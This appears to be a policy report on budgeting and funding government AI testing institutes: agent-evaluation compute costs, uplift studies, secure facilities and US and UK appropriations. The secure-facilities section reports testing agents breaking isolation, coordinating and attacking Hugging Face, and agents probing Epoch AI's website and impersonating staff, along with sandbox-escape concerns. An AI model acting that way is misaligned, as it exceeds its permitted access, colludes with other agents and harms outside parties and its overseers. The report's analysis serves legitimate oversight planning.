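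Extra computing helped much less in some other fields:

| Benchmark | Increase in token limit | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (software) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
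| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in software are small partly because testers already set generous computing limits there. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, by contrast, even a 625-fold increase made almost no difference. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. An institute that tests medical advice could therefore probably keep its limits low and save the money for hacking tests.

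The direction of AISI's finding for hacking is convincing, but the exact horizons are less certain because they come from a curve fitted to only five attempts per task. In the main experiment, the scoring counts a model's best answer out of many, which overstates its usefulness if a real user couldn't tell which answer was right. This matters less for hacking, where success is usually obvious. AISI also deliberately kept its methods simple, so a skilled attacker with better tools might get better results from the same model.

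AISI acknowledges that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". In its March 2026 work with Irregular, each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by about the same amount, so each equal gain needed twice as many extra tokens as the one before. AISI is trying to define a minimum informative budget, the point at which more tokens no longer let the model solve new tasks, and to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

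Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It tends to fall as the token limit rises, then climb once the extra tokens go mostly to hopeless attempts. The limit with the lowest cost per success is reasonable for modelling a criminal who wants value for money. A hostile state might pay far more for one successful attack, so an institute concerned about states should test above that limit.

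Other ways to save money work less well for agent tests. Evaluators can shrink a question-and-answer benchmark 100-fold or more and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agents, *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the best reduction at 2 to 3.5 times. Shi and colleagues stopped attempts early, using software that predicts from an agent's behaviour whether it will succeed. This saved 13% to 26% of the steps, and the predictions were right 89% to 97% of the time.

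However, their software learns from other agents' attempts at the same tasks, and an institute with a new, secret test won't have any such attempts. The software could also stop a run that was about to succeed after 40 million tokens, and AISI worries about missing those late successes.

### Cheaper models and longer tasks

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The decline is fastest soon after a model first reaches a given score, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

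Harder tasks need more computing. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, a single attempt that uses a billion tokens costs $5,000. Ten attempts at each of 100 such tasks would cost $5 million, half of CAISI's annual budget.

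An institute doesn't get the full benefit of the 13-fold fall in prices. Much of the saving comes from switching to a newer, cheaper model that performs as well as an old one, and an institute can't switch when its job is to test the newest model. It will save money when it repeats old tests, but as models improve it will need longer tasks and higher token limits. The cost of testing the newest models could therefore rise even as AI gets cheaper for other users.

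Falling prices can also overturn a finding that an attack is too expensive to be a threat. Bowley estimated that one full completion of The Last Ones by Claude Mythos Preview cost $2,900 to $3,500, since only three of ten attempts succeeded. A human expert would charge $1,750 to $2,625 for 14 hours' work, so the human looked cheaper. AISI now estimates that the job takes an expert about 20 hours, which would cost $2,500 to $3,800, about the same as the model. If the model's price fell 13-fold in a year, a successful attack would cost roughly $220 to $270. Roodman and Bye measured prices on mathematics, science and games, so the price of hacking may not fall at the same rate. Still, an institute that dismisses an attack as too expensive should say when it will check the price again.

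### Laboratory uplift studies

An evaluation of biological risk may need human volunteers. In a laboratory uplift study, researchers randomly assign volunteers to attempt harmless stand-ins for dangerous procedures with or without an AI model. If the group using the model does clearly better, the model may be giving practical help that a written exam would not reveal.

Most of the cost recurs with each new model. If an institute paid 50 volunteers $30 an hour for 40 hours each, it would spend $60,000 before paying for laboratory space, materials or supervisors. It can't reuse those volunteers on the next model, because they have already learned the procedures. Recruiting new ones takes time, and the developer may have released another model before the results are ready.

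Published prices for biology studies from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, so an institute would need quotes from several laboratories. It could save money by running these studies only on models that have done unusually well on cheaper written tests.

### Secure facilities

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, an outside platform. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated and about 700 took part in the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Government institutes run the same kind of test, and a public body would struggle to explain why it had let its agents attack a company.

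Secure testing therefore needs its own line in the budget. The institute has to pay for isolated networks, people who watch the agents as they work, a reliable way to stop every run at once, and records that the agents can't alter. It can spread the cost of the facility over many evaluations, but it has to pay for monitoring on every run.

Investigating a failure can cost more than the evaluation. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating one. They used about $400,000 in computing credits, partly because they needed AI agents to help analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI supplied the credits free, but an institute investigating an accident in its own laboratory might have to pay full price.

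There were other cases besides the July attack and AISI's own incident. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists three events in October 2026 in which agents in another organisation's evaluation probed Epoch's website and impersonated staff, but did not reach any private data.

Free software can reduce the set-up cost. AISI has released a toolkit for building sandboxes, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) announced the open-source release of Hawk, its platform for running evaluations on a large scale, which at least one government unit uses. But neither tool removes the need for security staff. In July 2026 AISI described using frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in its research platform. An institute should repeat this check whenever it receives a more capable model, because that model may be able to escape a sandbox that contained earlier ones.

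## Estimating the budget of a whole institute

A government can estimate an institute's budget from the bottom up or from the top down. A bottom-up estimate lists what the institute must do and adds up the costs. A top-down estimate starts from a known figure, such as the budget of another country's institute, and adjusts it for size.

GAO's *Cost Estimating Methods*, guidance from the US government's audit office, calls the bottom-up method an engineering build-up. Most top-down estimates are versions of GAO's other two methods, analogy and parametric estimation. An analogy adjusts the cost of a similar programme, and a parametric estimate uses a statistical relationship between cost and something measurable. GAO says the best choice depends on how far along the programme is, because a new one has little cost data of its own.

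### From a list of tasks to a budget

The most detailed public estimate of a testing institute's budget is for CAISI. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published it in May 2026 as part of an argument for increasing the centre's funding. IFP estimated CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, including part of a loan.

IFP took the tasks that the AI Action Plan and Lutnick's 2025 announcement had given the centre and grouped them into four workstreams: bringing AI experts into government, developing evaluations and standards, monitoring AI and running the evaluations, and sharing the results with industry and other countries.

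IFP then estimated how many staff each task would need. Suppose a centre runs three tests (hacking, biology and hidden backdoors) on each of 12 new models a year. If each test occupies three people for two weeks, the work takes 216 person-weeks. One person works about 44 weeks a year, so the centre needs about five people. The staff needed for research on how China uses AI are much harder to calculate, so that estimate relies on judgement. IFP consulted people at leading evaluation organisations and compared its staff numbers with those of similar bodies, including AISI.

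IFP then estimated that each post would cost about $350,000 a year. It started with a salary of $195,200, the top of the highest ordinary federal pay grade in the Washington area in 2025. It multiplied this by 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs, because NIST's internal operations cost 1.78 times its salaries. IFP used the same estimate for every post, which it admits is too high for administrators and too low for senior engineers.

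Finally, IFP added the cost of support staff, plus 10% of staff costs for other overheads. It then added 10% of the new subtotal for contracts and grants and 8% for computing.

This method produced two budgets. An "equipped" centre that could do everything on the list would cost $84 million a year. A "limited" one would cost $26 million, close to the $27 million the president requested for fiscal 2027.

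The limited centre would still test new American and foreign models for the main risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, backdoors and Chinese propaganda, but it would run fewer tests, less often. It would have no staff for hackathons or for joint work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It could do little to help set up a planned clearing house where banks and utilities would report attacks that used AI, or to write AI incidents into industry standards. It also couldn't actively help companies protect their AI secrets from theft.

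Dropping the hackathons would probably do little harm. The limited centre would also have little capacity to tell intelligence agencies what to look for in foreign AI projects, which is a more serious loss. It can test only the models it can obtain, so it would learn little from its own tests about models that foreign developers keep private.

### Rebuilding the $84 million

IFP gives a cost for each workstream and the percentages it added, which is enough to reconstruct most of the budget. The numbers of posts, the support costs and the dollar amounts for the three percentages below are calculated from IFP's published figures, not taken directly from them.

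The four workstreams together cost $52.0 million, which pays for about 149 posts. Adding 10% and then 18% multiplies staff costs by 1.298. Dividing $84 million by 1.298 gives a total staff cost of $64.7 million. The remaining $12.7 million must be the cost of support staff.

| Item | Cost, $ million | Posts at $350,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | 3.5 | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | 24.6 | 70 |
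| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | 13.7 | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards, industry | 10.2 | 29 |
| Leadership, operations and other support | 12.7 | 36 |
| Other overheads (10% of staff costs) | 6.5 | – |
| Contracts and grants (10% of subtotal) | 7.1 | – |
| Computing (8% of subtotal) | 5.7 | – |
| **Total** | **84.0** | **185** |

(Posts do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

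IFP says it assumed between six and ten technical staff for each support worker, but its 149 technical posts and 36 support posts give a ratio of only about four to one. The whole budget would be about $79 million at six to one and about $74 million at ten to one, which is $5 million to $10 million below IFP's estimate. IFP's appendix doesn't explain the gap. IFP may have added leadership and briefing teams on top of the ratio, and anyone who wants to use the estimate should check this in the spreadsheet published with it. Four to one is not an extravagant ratio for a body that has to deal with lawyers, ministers and security vetting.

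The estimate may also count some overheads twice. The 1.8 multiplier already covers NIST's internal running costs, and IFP adds another 10% for "other overhead". Without that 10%, the total falls to about $76 million.

If the same percentages apply to the limited centre, its $26 million would pay for about 57 posts and $1.8 million of computing. At $250,000 per evaluation, as in the earlier example, the computing money would cover about seven evaluations a year.

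### Changing the assumptions

A bottom-up estimate is useful partly because anyone who disagrees with an assumption can change it and see what happens to the total.

| Change to the equipped budget | New total | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Computing costs three times as much | $95 million | +$11 million |
| Each post costs 20% more | $101 million | +$17 million |
| Another agency takes over ten biology posts | $79 million | −$5 million |

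Computing is the weakest part of IFP's method. IFP estimates it as a percentage of staff costs, but the bill depends on how many models an institute tests and how long the tasks are. For the 36 evaluations in the example above (three tests on each of 12 models), with 1,000 attempts per evaluation, computing would cost about $360,000 at the $10 per attempt that AISI has reported, and $9 million at $250 per attempt. IFP's $5.7 million lies between the two, so it is reasonable for current tests. But a single evaluation built from week-long tasks could cost $5 million, as calculated earlier, which is nearly the whole allowance.

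Tripling the computing budget adds only 14% to the total. An institute that expects longer tasks can therefore ask for much more computing without greatly increasing its total request. It would do better to price computing from its own test plan, with a separate line for each type of test, so that the finance ministry can see what a cut would remove.

Pay matters more, because staff account for 77% of the budget. But the $17 million in the table is probably too high, because IFP's formula raises every other cost along with salaries, and higher salaries don't increase costs such as rent. If only salaries and benefits rose by 20%, with benefits at 30% of salary, the increase would be about $9 million. Federal pay limits determine whether the centre may pay more at all.

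Another agency might take on the biological tests. IFP already expects the Energy Department or the Department of Homeland Security to help build them, so its figures may already include some of the saving shown in the table. If those agencies don't help and CAISI has to hire ten more biologists than planned, the budget rises by about $5 million.

Moving work to another agency also doesn't eliminate its cost. The Center for AI Policy's *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024) reports that in March 2024 the Biden administration proposed $50 million for the US institute and another $37 million for the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department. An estimate based only on the institute's budget would have missed more than two-fifths of the combined request.

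Britain has also put biological work outside its institute. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. But the lab's main job is to use AI to detect biological threats, so AISI may still have to test whether models help people create them.

IFP's most doubtful assumption is that tests will last "many years" before they need major updates, so the engineers who build them could later move to other work. METR's experience suggests otherwise, since it removed or updated 68 of its 170 tasks within ten months. If government tests go out of date as quickly, most of the 70 development posts will have to be permanent.

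The budget also has no separate line for secure facilities or laboratory uplift studies, so the centre would have to pay for them from overheads and contracts, which together total less than $14 million. An institute that plans to run several uplift studies a year should estimate their cost separately before it adopts IFP's percentages.

A new institute also shouldn't request the full amount for its first year. If it starts with 30 people and recruits steadily until it has 185 at the end of the year, it will employ about 108 on average, and its staff will cost $38 million instead of $65 million. Leaving money unspent in the first year would make it easier for a finance ministry to cut the institute's budget in the second.

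### A second estimate

The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, published a bottom-up estimate in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), six months before IFP's. It proposed $59.2 million a year for CAISI. Its cost per post, $342,000, and its computing budget were both almost the same as IFP's.

| | *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* | IFP, equipped |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 100 | About 185 |
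| Cost per post | $342,000 | About $350,000 |
| Contracts and grants | $20 million (includes events and travel) | About $7.1 million |
| Computing | $5 million | About $5.7 million |
| Total | $59.2 million | $84 million |

The two estimates therefore differ mainly on how many people the centre needs and how much work it should buy from others. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* proposes ten posts each for cyber experts, biology experts, specialists in Chinese influence on models, and information security. These round numbers seem to come more from a plausible organisation chart than from a count of the hours needed. IFP worked from a longer list of tasks but also relied on judgement to decide how many people each task needs.

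Spending more on contracts has some advantages. An institute can end a contract faster than it can dismiss staff, and an outside biology laboratory already has the equipment and safety approvals. But too much contracting can leave an institute without enough in-house experts to judge a contractor's tests.

NIST's earlier request for an additional $47.7 million for AI, which *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (Robusto, 2025) urged Congress to grant, gives a rough check on scale. That money was for all of NIST's AI work, so the testing centre's share would have been smaller. Since then, the estimates have risen and the list of tasks has grown. A centre with the duties CAISI had in mid-2026 would be hard to staff for less than about $50 million, though none of the estimates shows that $84 million is the right amount.

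### Using another country's budget

AISI is the obvious comparison for CAISI. Britain's science department, DSIT (2025), allocated it £66 million for 2025–26 and planned £60 million a year from then until 2029–30. In October 2026, Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to $161 million. At that rate, AISI's budget was about $89 million in 2025–26 and would be about $81 million a year under the plan. IFP's $84 million for an equipped CAISI falls between those two figures.

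The match is weaker evidence than it looks because IFP checked its staff numbers against AISI's, which partly explains the similarity. DSIT also describes its plan as enough to "maintain current operations", so £60 million is a poor guide to the budget of an institute that has to grow.

The budget gap between the two existing institutes depends on which figures one uses. ABC News reported that CAISI gets about one-eighth of AISI's budget, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* said in July 2026 that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding. Both ratios are defensible, since the first fits CAISI's $10 million appropriation and AISI's £60 million, and the second fits $15 million for CAISI, including the loan, and £66 million for AISI.

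Transformer also reported that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. If so, AISI has up to twice as much money per employee, even though British public salaries are generally lower. AISI funds outside research as well as its own, which probably explains part of the difference. A government that set its budget by multiplying AISI's headcount by an average salary would therefore have much less to spend than AISI does.

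### Where the $850 million comes from

IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on testing if it spent the same fraction of its government budget as Britain does. That is ten times IFP's own estimate of what CAISI needs. The calculation multiplies AISI's budget by the ratio of American to British government spending, and both spending figures are open to dispute.

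British government spending can mean at least two things. Total spending includes pensions, benefits and debt interest, and came to £1,365.6 billion in 2025–26, according to Financial News' *Public spending rises 5.8% to £1,365.6bn as debt interest falls* (2026). Departmental spending, which covers the budgets the Treasury fixes in advance, was £595.9 billion in 2024–25, according to HM Treasury's *Public spending statistics* (2026).

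*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* put CAISI's $10 million at 0.00014% of the US federal budget, which implies a total budget of about $7 trillion. The nearest American equivalent of departmental spending is discretionary spending, which Congress approves each year and which totals roughly $1.8 trillion. The table uses AISI's £66 million throughout.

| British spending | AISI's share | American spending | Equivalent for CAISI |
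|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.0048% | Total federal, $7 trillion | $340 million |
| Departmental | 0.011% | Total federal, $7 trillion | $775 million |
| Departmental | 0.011% | Discretionary, $1.8 trillion | $200 million |

Only the second row comes near IFP's figure, so IFP probably divided by departmental spending. If so, it compared a British figure that leaves out most pensions and debt interest with an American one that includes them. Using total government spending for both countries gives about $340 million, which is still four times the equipped budget but well under half of IFP's figure.

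The answer changes by a factor of almost four depending on the denominator. The third row is an imperfect comparison because British departmental spending includes the National Health Service, while Medicare and Medicaid mostly fall outside American discretionary spending. The first row is also imperfect, since the British total includes local councils and the American one leaves out most of what states and cities spend.

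The numerator, AISI's budget, is no more stable. In October 2026 the British government announced an additional £120 million for AISI without saying how many years it would cover. Spread over four years, the money would raise the budget to £90 million a year, and the total-to-total comparison would give about $460 million. If AISI received it all in one year, its budget would be £180 million, including the planned £60 million, and the comparison would give about $920 million, even though CAISI's work would be the same.

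A ratio based on one country is a parametric estimate with a single data point. It also assumes that testing costs grow with the size of the government, which is mostly untrue because the same model needs the same number of attempts in London and in Washington, and the tokens cost the same. Britain's ratio would give a government with total spending of £50 billion a budget of £2.4 million, enough for about nine posts at IFP's cost per post. That government could not run a serious testing programme with nine people, and it would do better to specialise in one type of test or join a larger partner. For the United States, the ratio gives a budget far larger than anyone has explained how to spend.

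Some costs rise with the size of the government, because a larger government has more agencies to brief and more of its own systems to protect. An estimator could scale those costs with size and leave the costs of testing models unchanged.

### Other bodies that test for safety

Comparisons with other kinds of safety testing have similar problems. The US road safety agency, whose crash tests ABC News contrasts with AI testing, has had a budget of more than $1 billion in recent years, but most of it goes to the states as grants for work such as enforcing drink-driving and seat-belt laws. Comparing CAISI's $10 million with the whole $1 billion would greatly exaggerate the gap in testing budgets, so a fair comparison would count only the agency's spending on crash tests and vehicle research.

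Crash testing also costs less to repeat. A crash laboratory can use the same wall and dummies for years, and unlike an AI institute, it doesn't have to guard against the possibility that what it's testing might try to escape. But a crash laboratory has to buy and destroy a car for every result, an expense an AI institute doesn't have.

The UK's National Measurement System is a closer match, because DSIT pays for it from the same research budget as AISI. It supports the laboratories that maintain the country's measurement standards, such as those for the kilogram and the volt. DSIT gave it £130 million in 2025–26, about twice AISI's budget, and plans to raise that to £145 million by 2029–30. AISI's planned budget stays flat at £60 million over the same years, not counting the money announced in October 2026. The measurement system mostly works on quantities that scientists already know how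 to define, while AISI still has to work out what many of its tests measure.

IFP adds that an equipped CAISI would cost about as much as one F-35 fighter jet, or slightly less than an hour of the US military's budget. These comparisons show that the United States could easily afford $84 million, but they would show the same for $40 million or $90 million. A finance ministry that asks why the institute needs 70 people to develop tests will instead want to see the list of tests.

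## Getting the money and keeping it

Most of a testing institute's budget goes on salaries, so it needs money it can count on for several years. Neither of the two oldest institutes has that. Congress has given CAISI small, capped sums, one year at a time. The British government planned AISI's funding up to 2030, but the funding shrank after inflation. In October 2026 the government added a large sum without saying how many years it has to last.

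### Where CAISI's money comes from

The American institute got its first dedicated money in March 2024, when Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on it. The Biden administration proposed $50 million for fiscal 2025, but the institute didn't get it because Congress funded the government with a continuing resolution for that whole year.

Fiscal 2026 began with a 43-day shutdown, and President Trump did not sign the bill that funds NIST until 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year. House and Senate negotiators put their instructions on AI in a joint explanatory statement, which accompanies the law and divides its large sums into smaller ones. According to Federal Budget IQ, which tracks federal spending, NIST had to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million of that could go to CAISI.

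The $55 million for AI at NIST is a minimum, but the $10 million for the testing centre is a maximum, so NIST could give the centre nothing and still follow the negotiators' instruction. The wording protects NIST's AI work in general but not the centre. When money is short, an agency will usually meet its minimums first and look for savings in whatever has only a maximum.

Both limits are weaker than a figure in the law itself. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the US Supreme Court held that committee documents don't legally bind an agency that has received a lump sum. Agencies mostly follow them anyway, because the same committees write the next year's funding bill.

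An institute's funding would be safer if the law set a minimum for it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), a draft of the fiscal 2027 bill, has a good model in its paragraph on the International Trade Administration. The agency would get $590 million, with at least $16.4 million reserved for enforcing trade rules against China. It could keep $102 million of the total until September 2028, and it could retain $12 million in fees. CAISI's supporters could ask for a similar minimum, and for money that stays available into a second year, since a centre that recruits slowly will often have some left when the fiscal year ends in September.

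NIST also obtained a $10 million loan for the institute from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends federal agencies money for technology projects. Agencies repay the fund out of later budgets, sometimes only in part. If NIST had to repay the whole loan over five years, it would owe $2 million a year, a fifth of CAISI's appropriation.

IFP's $15 million estimate of CAISI's budget seems to include about half of this loan. Some accounts give $11 million, which may be the appropriation plus a little money from elsewhere in NIST, but that is a guess.

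If Congress raised the centre's budget to $27 million, the increase would be 170% from $10 million but only 80% from $15 million. If the centre is spending $15 million, it will lose a third of its money when the loan runs out, even if Congress never votes for a cut. At IFP's cost per post, that $5 million would pay for about 14 people.

### The fight over fiscal 2027

For fiscal 2027, the White House asked for much more money for CAISI but much less for NIST, the agency that houses it. Reports put the CAISI request at either $27 million or $28 million, probably because of rounding. NIST's main research account would fall from $1,249.2 million to $729.2 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026).

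The cut to NIST's laboratories and measurement work would be about 14%, from about $844 million in 2026. The overall cut is larger, at 42%, because the 2026 total also included about $405 million for community projects, which members of Congress secure for their own states and districts.

CAISI's increase would have to fit inside the smaller total. If the centre got $27 million of the $729 million, funding for the rest of NIST's laboratory work would fall by 16%, from $834 million to $702 million. Other laboratory heads might reasonably blame the centre for part of their loss. That would be awkward for a small centre that depends on NIST's lawyers, computer scientists and security staff.

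| | NIST in total | Laboratories, without community projects | Help for small manufacturers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026, enacted | $1,847 million | About $844 million | $175 million |
| President's request for 2027 | $854 million | $729 million | None |
| House bill for 2027 | $1.3 billion | $725 million | $175 million |

The House figure for NIST's total comes from a summary by the House Appropriations Committee, and the House figures in the other two columns come from a summary by the committee's Democrats. The House bill would reverse a little under half of the president's cut to NIST as a whole. It would keep the manufacturing programme, which has clients all over the country, but give the laboratories about $4 million less than the president asked for. Spending that voters can see at home seems to have been easier to defend than measurement research, the category that includes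 CAISI's money.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release its version, the *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, until 12 November, six weeks into the financial year. The draft was still dated "June", and its cover note described it as preparation for a committee vote. It offers general support for AI and quantum research at NIST and two other science agencies.

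The Senate proposed more money for science than the president did. *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, from the Senate Appropriations Committee's Republicans, lists $24.9 billion for NASA, compared with the president's request of about $18.8 billion, and $6.2 billion for the ocean and weather agency, compared with his request of just under $5 billion. Senators who restored those budgets would probably also resist a 14% cut to NIST's laboratories. CAISI's share is harder to infer, because it depends on a line or two in the statement's passage on NIST. The words before the dollar figure matter, since "up to" sets a maximum and "no less than" sets a minimum. The Senate's wording could still change, because negotiators from both chambers write a joint statement before the final vote.

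The president's request is also a poor forecast of what Congress will provide. For fiscal 2026 he asked for 17.9% less for the departments and agencies in this bill as a whole, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*, and Congress gave them 0.2% more. Congress tends to ignore requests for cuts in this bill, but it can just as easily ignore a request to increase CAISI's funding.

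A continuing resolution has kept the government open since October and expires on 11 December 2026. In mid-November, the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* described funding levels as still unsettled. At last year's rate of up to $10 million a year, CAISI would get at most about $2 million for the 72 days the resolution covers. At the requested $27 million a year, it would have received $5.3 million.

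Congress can pass the full-year bill, extend the stopgap or let funding lapse. An institute's head should plan for an extension, because extensions have been so common. An extension would probably hold CAISI at about $10 million into a fourth financial year, while frontier models need longer and more expensive tests. A lapse would interrupt any evaluation in progress, and a developer planning a December release probably would not wait for the testers to return.

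Winning a vote in Congress doesn't guarantee that an institute can spend the money. The White House budget office releases funds to agencies in instalments and can attach conditions. The Stand Up for Science Foundation, which campaigns for research funding, warns that without stronger wording in the law, the administration could delay or redirect the money Congress provides. This is particularly easy when the law sets only a maximum for a programme, because an administration that holds back money hasn't missed any target.

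### Britain's £240 million and the extra £120 million

AISI has had the more predictable budget, but its first multi-year settlement amounted to a cut. The June 2025 spending review gave it £240 million, part of £2 billion for the government's AI action plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The settlement covers four years, and holding AISI's budget at its 2025–26 level for that period would have taken £264 million.

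Inflation makes the cut larger. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029–30 will be worth about £55 million in 2025–26 prices, 16% less than AISI had that year. If they rise by 3%, the loss is 19%. Pay for AI engineers has been rising faster than most prices, so the effect on hiring could be even worse.

Of the nine organisations and programmes DSIT listed in the same plan, only AISI and Britain's contribution to EU research programmes were due to receive less in 2029–30 than in 2025–26. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research, was to go from £184 million to £400 million. DSIT also promised to look for chances to give the agency more, but made no such promise to AISI.

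DSIT also kept the right to move money between years, take back what a programme fails to spend and cut work that isn't delivering. A testing institute with thirty vacancies could therefore lose the salaries for those posts and have to ask for the money again once it found the right people. It could protect itself by telling the department early in the year how it would use an underspend, for example on human baselines or on tasks from outside contractors.

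HM Treasury announced the additional £120 million for AISI on 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget. It gave only a total for AISI, though in the same announcement it gave an annual figure of £10 million for studying how AI will change jobs.

| If the £120 million covers | Added each year | AISI's annual budget |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | £60 million | £120 million |
| Three years | £40 million | £100 million |
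| Four years | £30 million | £90 million |

The money is probably meant to cover three years. The financial year was more than half over when the Treasury announced it, so most of it will probably arrive from April 2027, and DSIT's existing plan ends in March 2030. On that assumption, AISI would have about £100 million a year. With 2% annual inflation, its budget would grow by about 40% in real terms between 2025–26 and 2029–30, instead of slowly declining.

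But the plan may not last that long. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) puts the next spending review in 2027, when ministers could add the extra money to AISI's permanent budget or let it run out. If it ran out in 2030, AISI's budget would fall from £100 million to £60 million. Until they decide, AISI would be taking a risk if it spent all the new money on permanent posts, because fixed-term contracts, secure facilities and research grants are easier to stop.

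AISI is also no longer the only British body with money for AI security. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, reported a package of more than £700 million, of which these are the main security items:

| Item | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing, research and technical standards |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Using AI to detect biological threats |
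| Other biosecurity work | £65 million | Surveillance and medical countermeasures |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | AI for cyber defence |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Detecting and responding to AI agents that escape control |
| Public service cyber security | £24 million | Protecting hospitals, schools and councils |

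AISI gets about a quarter of the £479 million in the table. The new agentic security unit is the closest to AISI's work, because AISI already studies how models evade control and has had agents misbehave in its tests. The unit could make good use of AISI's findings, but the two will compete to hire many of the same people. Ministers might also ask in 2027 why they are paying two bodies to understand runaway agents. AISI would benefit from agreeing a written division of work with the unit before then, with AISI testing models in the laboratory and the unit handling incidents outside it.

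### What other governments spend

The other institutes are mostly smaller, and their published budgets are hard to compare. Several figures below are the amounts governments announced when they set up the institute or its host, and later budgets may have changed them.

| Institute | Public figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million | Initial funding, moved from existing EU programmes |
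| Canada | C$50 million | Five years from 2024–25 |
| Singapore | S$50 million | Setting up the Digital Trust Centre in 2022, two years before it became the safety institute |
| Australia | A$29.9 million | Establishing the institute, announced in late 2025 |
| Japan | No separate total | Mixed with the budget of the host IT promotion agency |
| South Korea | No separate total | Mixed with the budget of the host electronics laboratory |

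Canada's C$50 million is spread over five years, which makes the annual figure C$10 million, similar to CAISI's annual appropriation. Part of the Canadian money pays for university research rather than testing. The EU's office has to enforce a law as well as test models, so its budget also covers lawyers and case handlers. Singapore's money paid for work on privacy technology before the centre was called a safety institute.

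Staff on loan make the comparison even harder. Japan's institute can use people whose ministries continue to pay them, so their cost never appears in its accounts. Anyone who wants a fair comparison should ask each institute how much it actually spent on testing last year, how many people did the testing, and who paid them.

### Other ways to pay for an institute

An institute whose government won't give it enough has several other places to look. Each one brings its own risks.

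| Source | Risk to independence | Risk to continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Parent agency's budget | The agency's head can reward or punish the institute in private | Support may end when the head changes |
| One-off fund or loan | Usually small, though the fund may set conditions | Money stops on a fixed date, and repayments reduce later budgets |
| Payment by other agencies | Clients choose the tests and may keep results secret | Each contract can end separately |
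| Charitable foundation | Donors may influence which projects go ahead | Donations vary from year to year |
| Industry levy | Companies may bargain over the institute's work and deadlines | Low if the law makes payment compulsory, but one large payer may matter too much |
| Company credits | The company can watch how testers use its model, or withdraw help after a bad result | Credits expire and can't pay wages |

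CAISI can get money fastest from its parent agency, NIST. Because the $55 million is a minimum, NIST can spend more on AI without a new law, and its laboratories can lend CAISI engineers or computers. Congress usually wants notice of large shifts between programmes, and a direct payment to CAISI of more than $10 million would exceed the negotiators' ceiling. Staff loans leave less of a record, which makes them convenient but also easy to reverse. They work best under a written agreement that sets a date before which the laboratory can't recall its people.

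Other agencies can pay for specific tests. The Economy Act of 1932 lets one US agency buy services from another, and NIST has long done paid work for the rest of the government. A defence agency could pay CAISI $2 million to test whether the models it is about to buy contain backdoors, which would fund five or six posts for a year. The client would probably read the results because it has a decision to make. But an institute that earned half its income this way would spend half its time on its clients' questions. It could reduce the drawbacks by capping client work at, say, a quarter of staff time and by keeping the right to reuse the test methods, even if the results stay classified.

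### Foundations and levies

Several American science agencies have a partner foundation, a separate charity that can accept private donations for the agency's work. A bill introduced in Congress in 2024 would have created one for NIST. A foundation could pay for things like fellowships or prizes faster than a government department can, because it doesn't have to wait for an appropriation.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) planned to use this model for a $100 million trial of the health effects of moderate drinking, with most of the money to come from alcohol companies through the agency's foundation. In 2018 NIH ended the trial after an inquiry found that its staff had courted the companies and that these contacts had cast doubt on the study's design. Routing the money through the foundation hadn't stopped the donors and scientists from talking to each other. The danger would be greater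 for an AI institute, because the most likely donors, or their investors, own the models it tests. A foundation could refuse money from developers and still accept it from philanthropists, though some of them made their fortunes in AI.

A levy is different because companies have no choice about paying. It is normal in other industries:

- The US Food and Drug Administration gets nearly half its budget from fees. In fiscal 2026, a company that applied for approval of a new drug with clinical data paid about $4.7 million.
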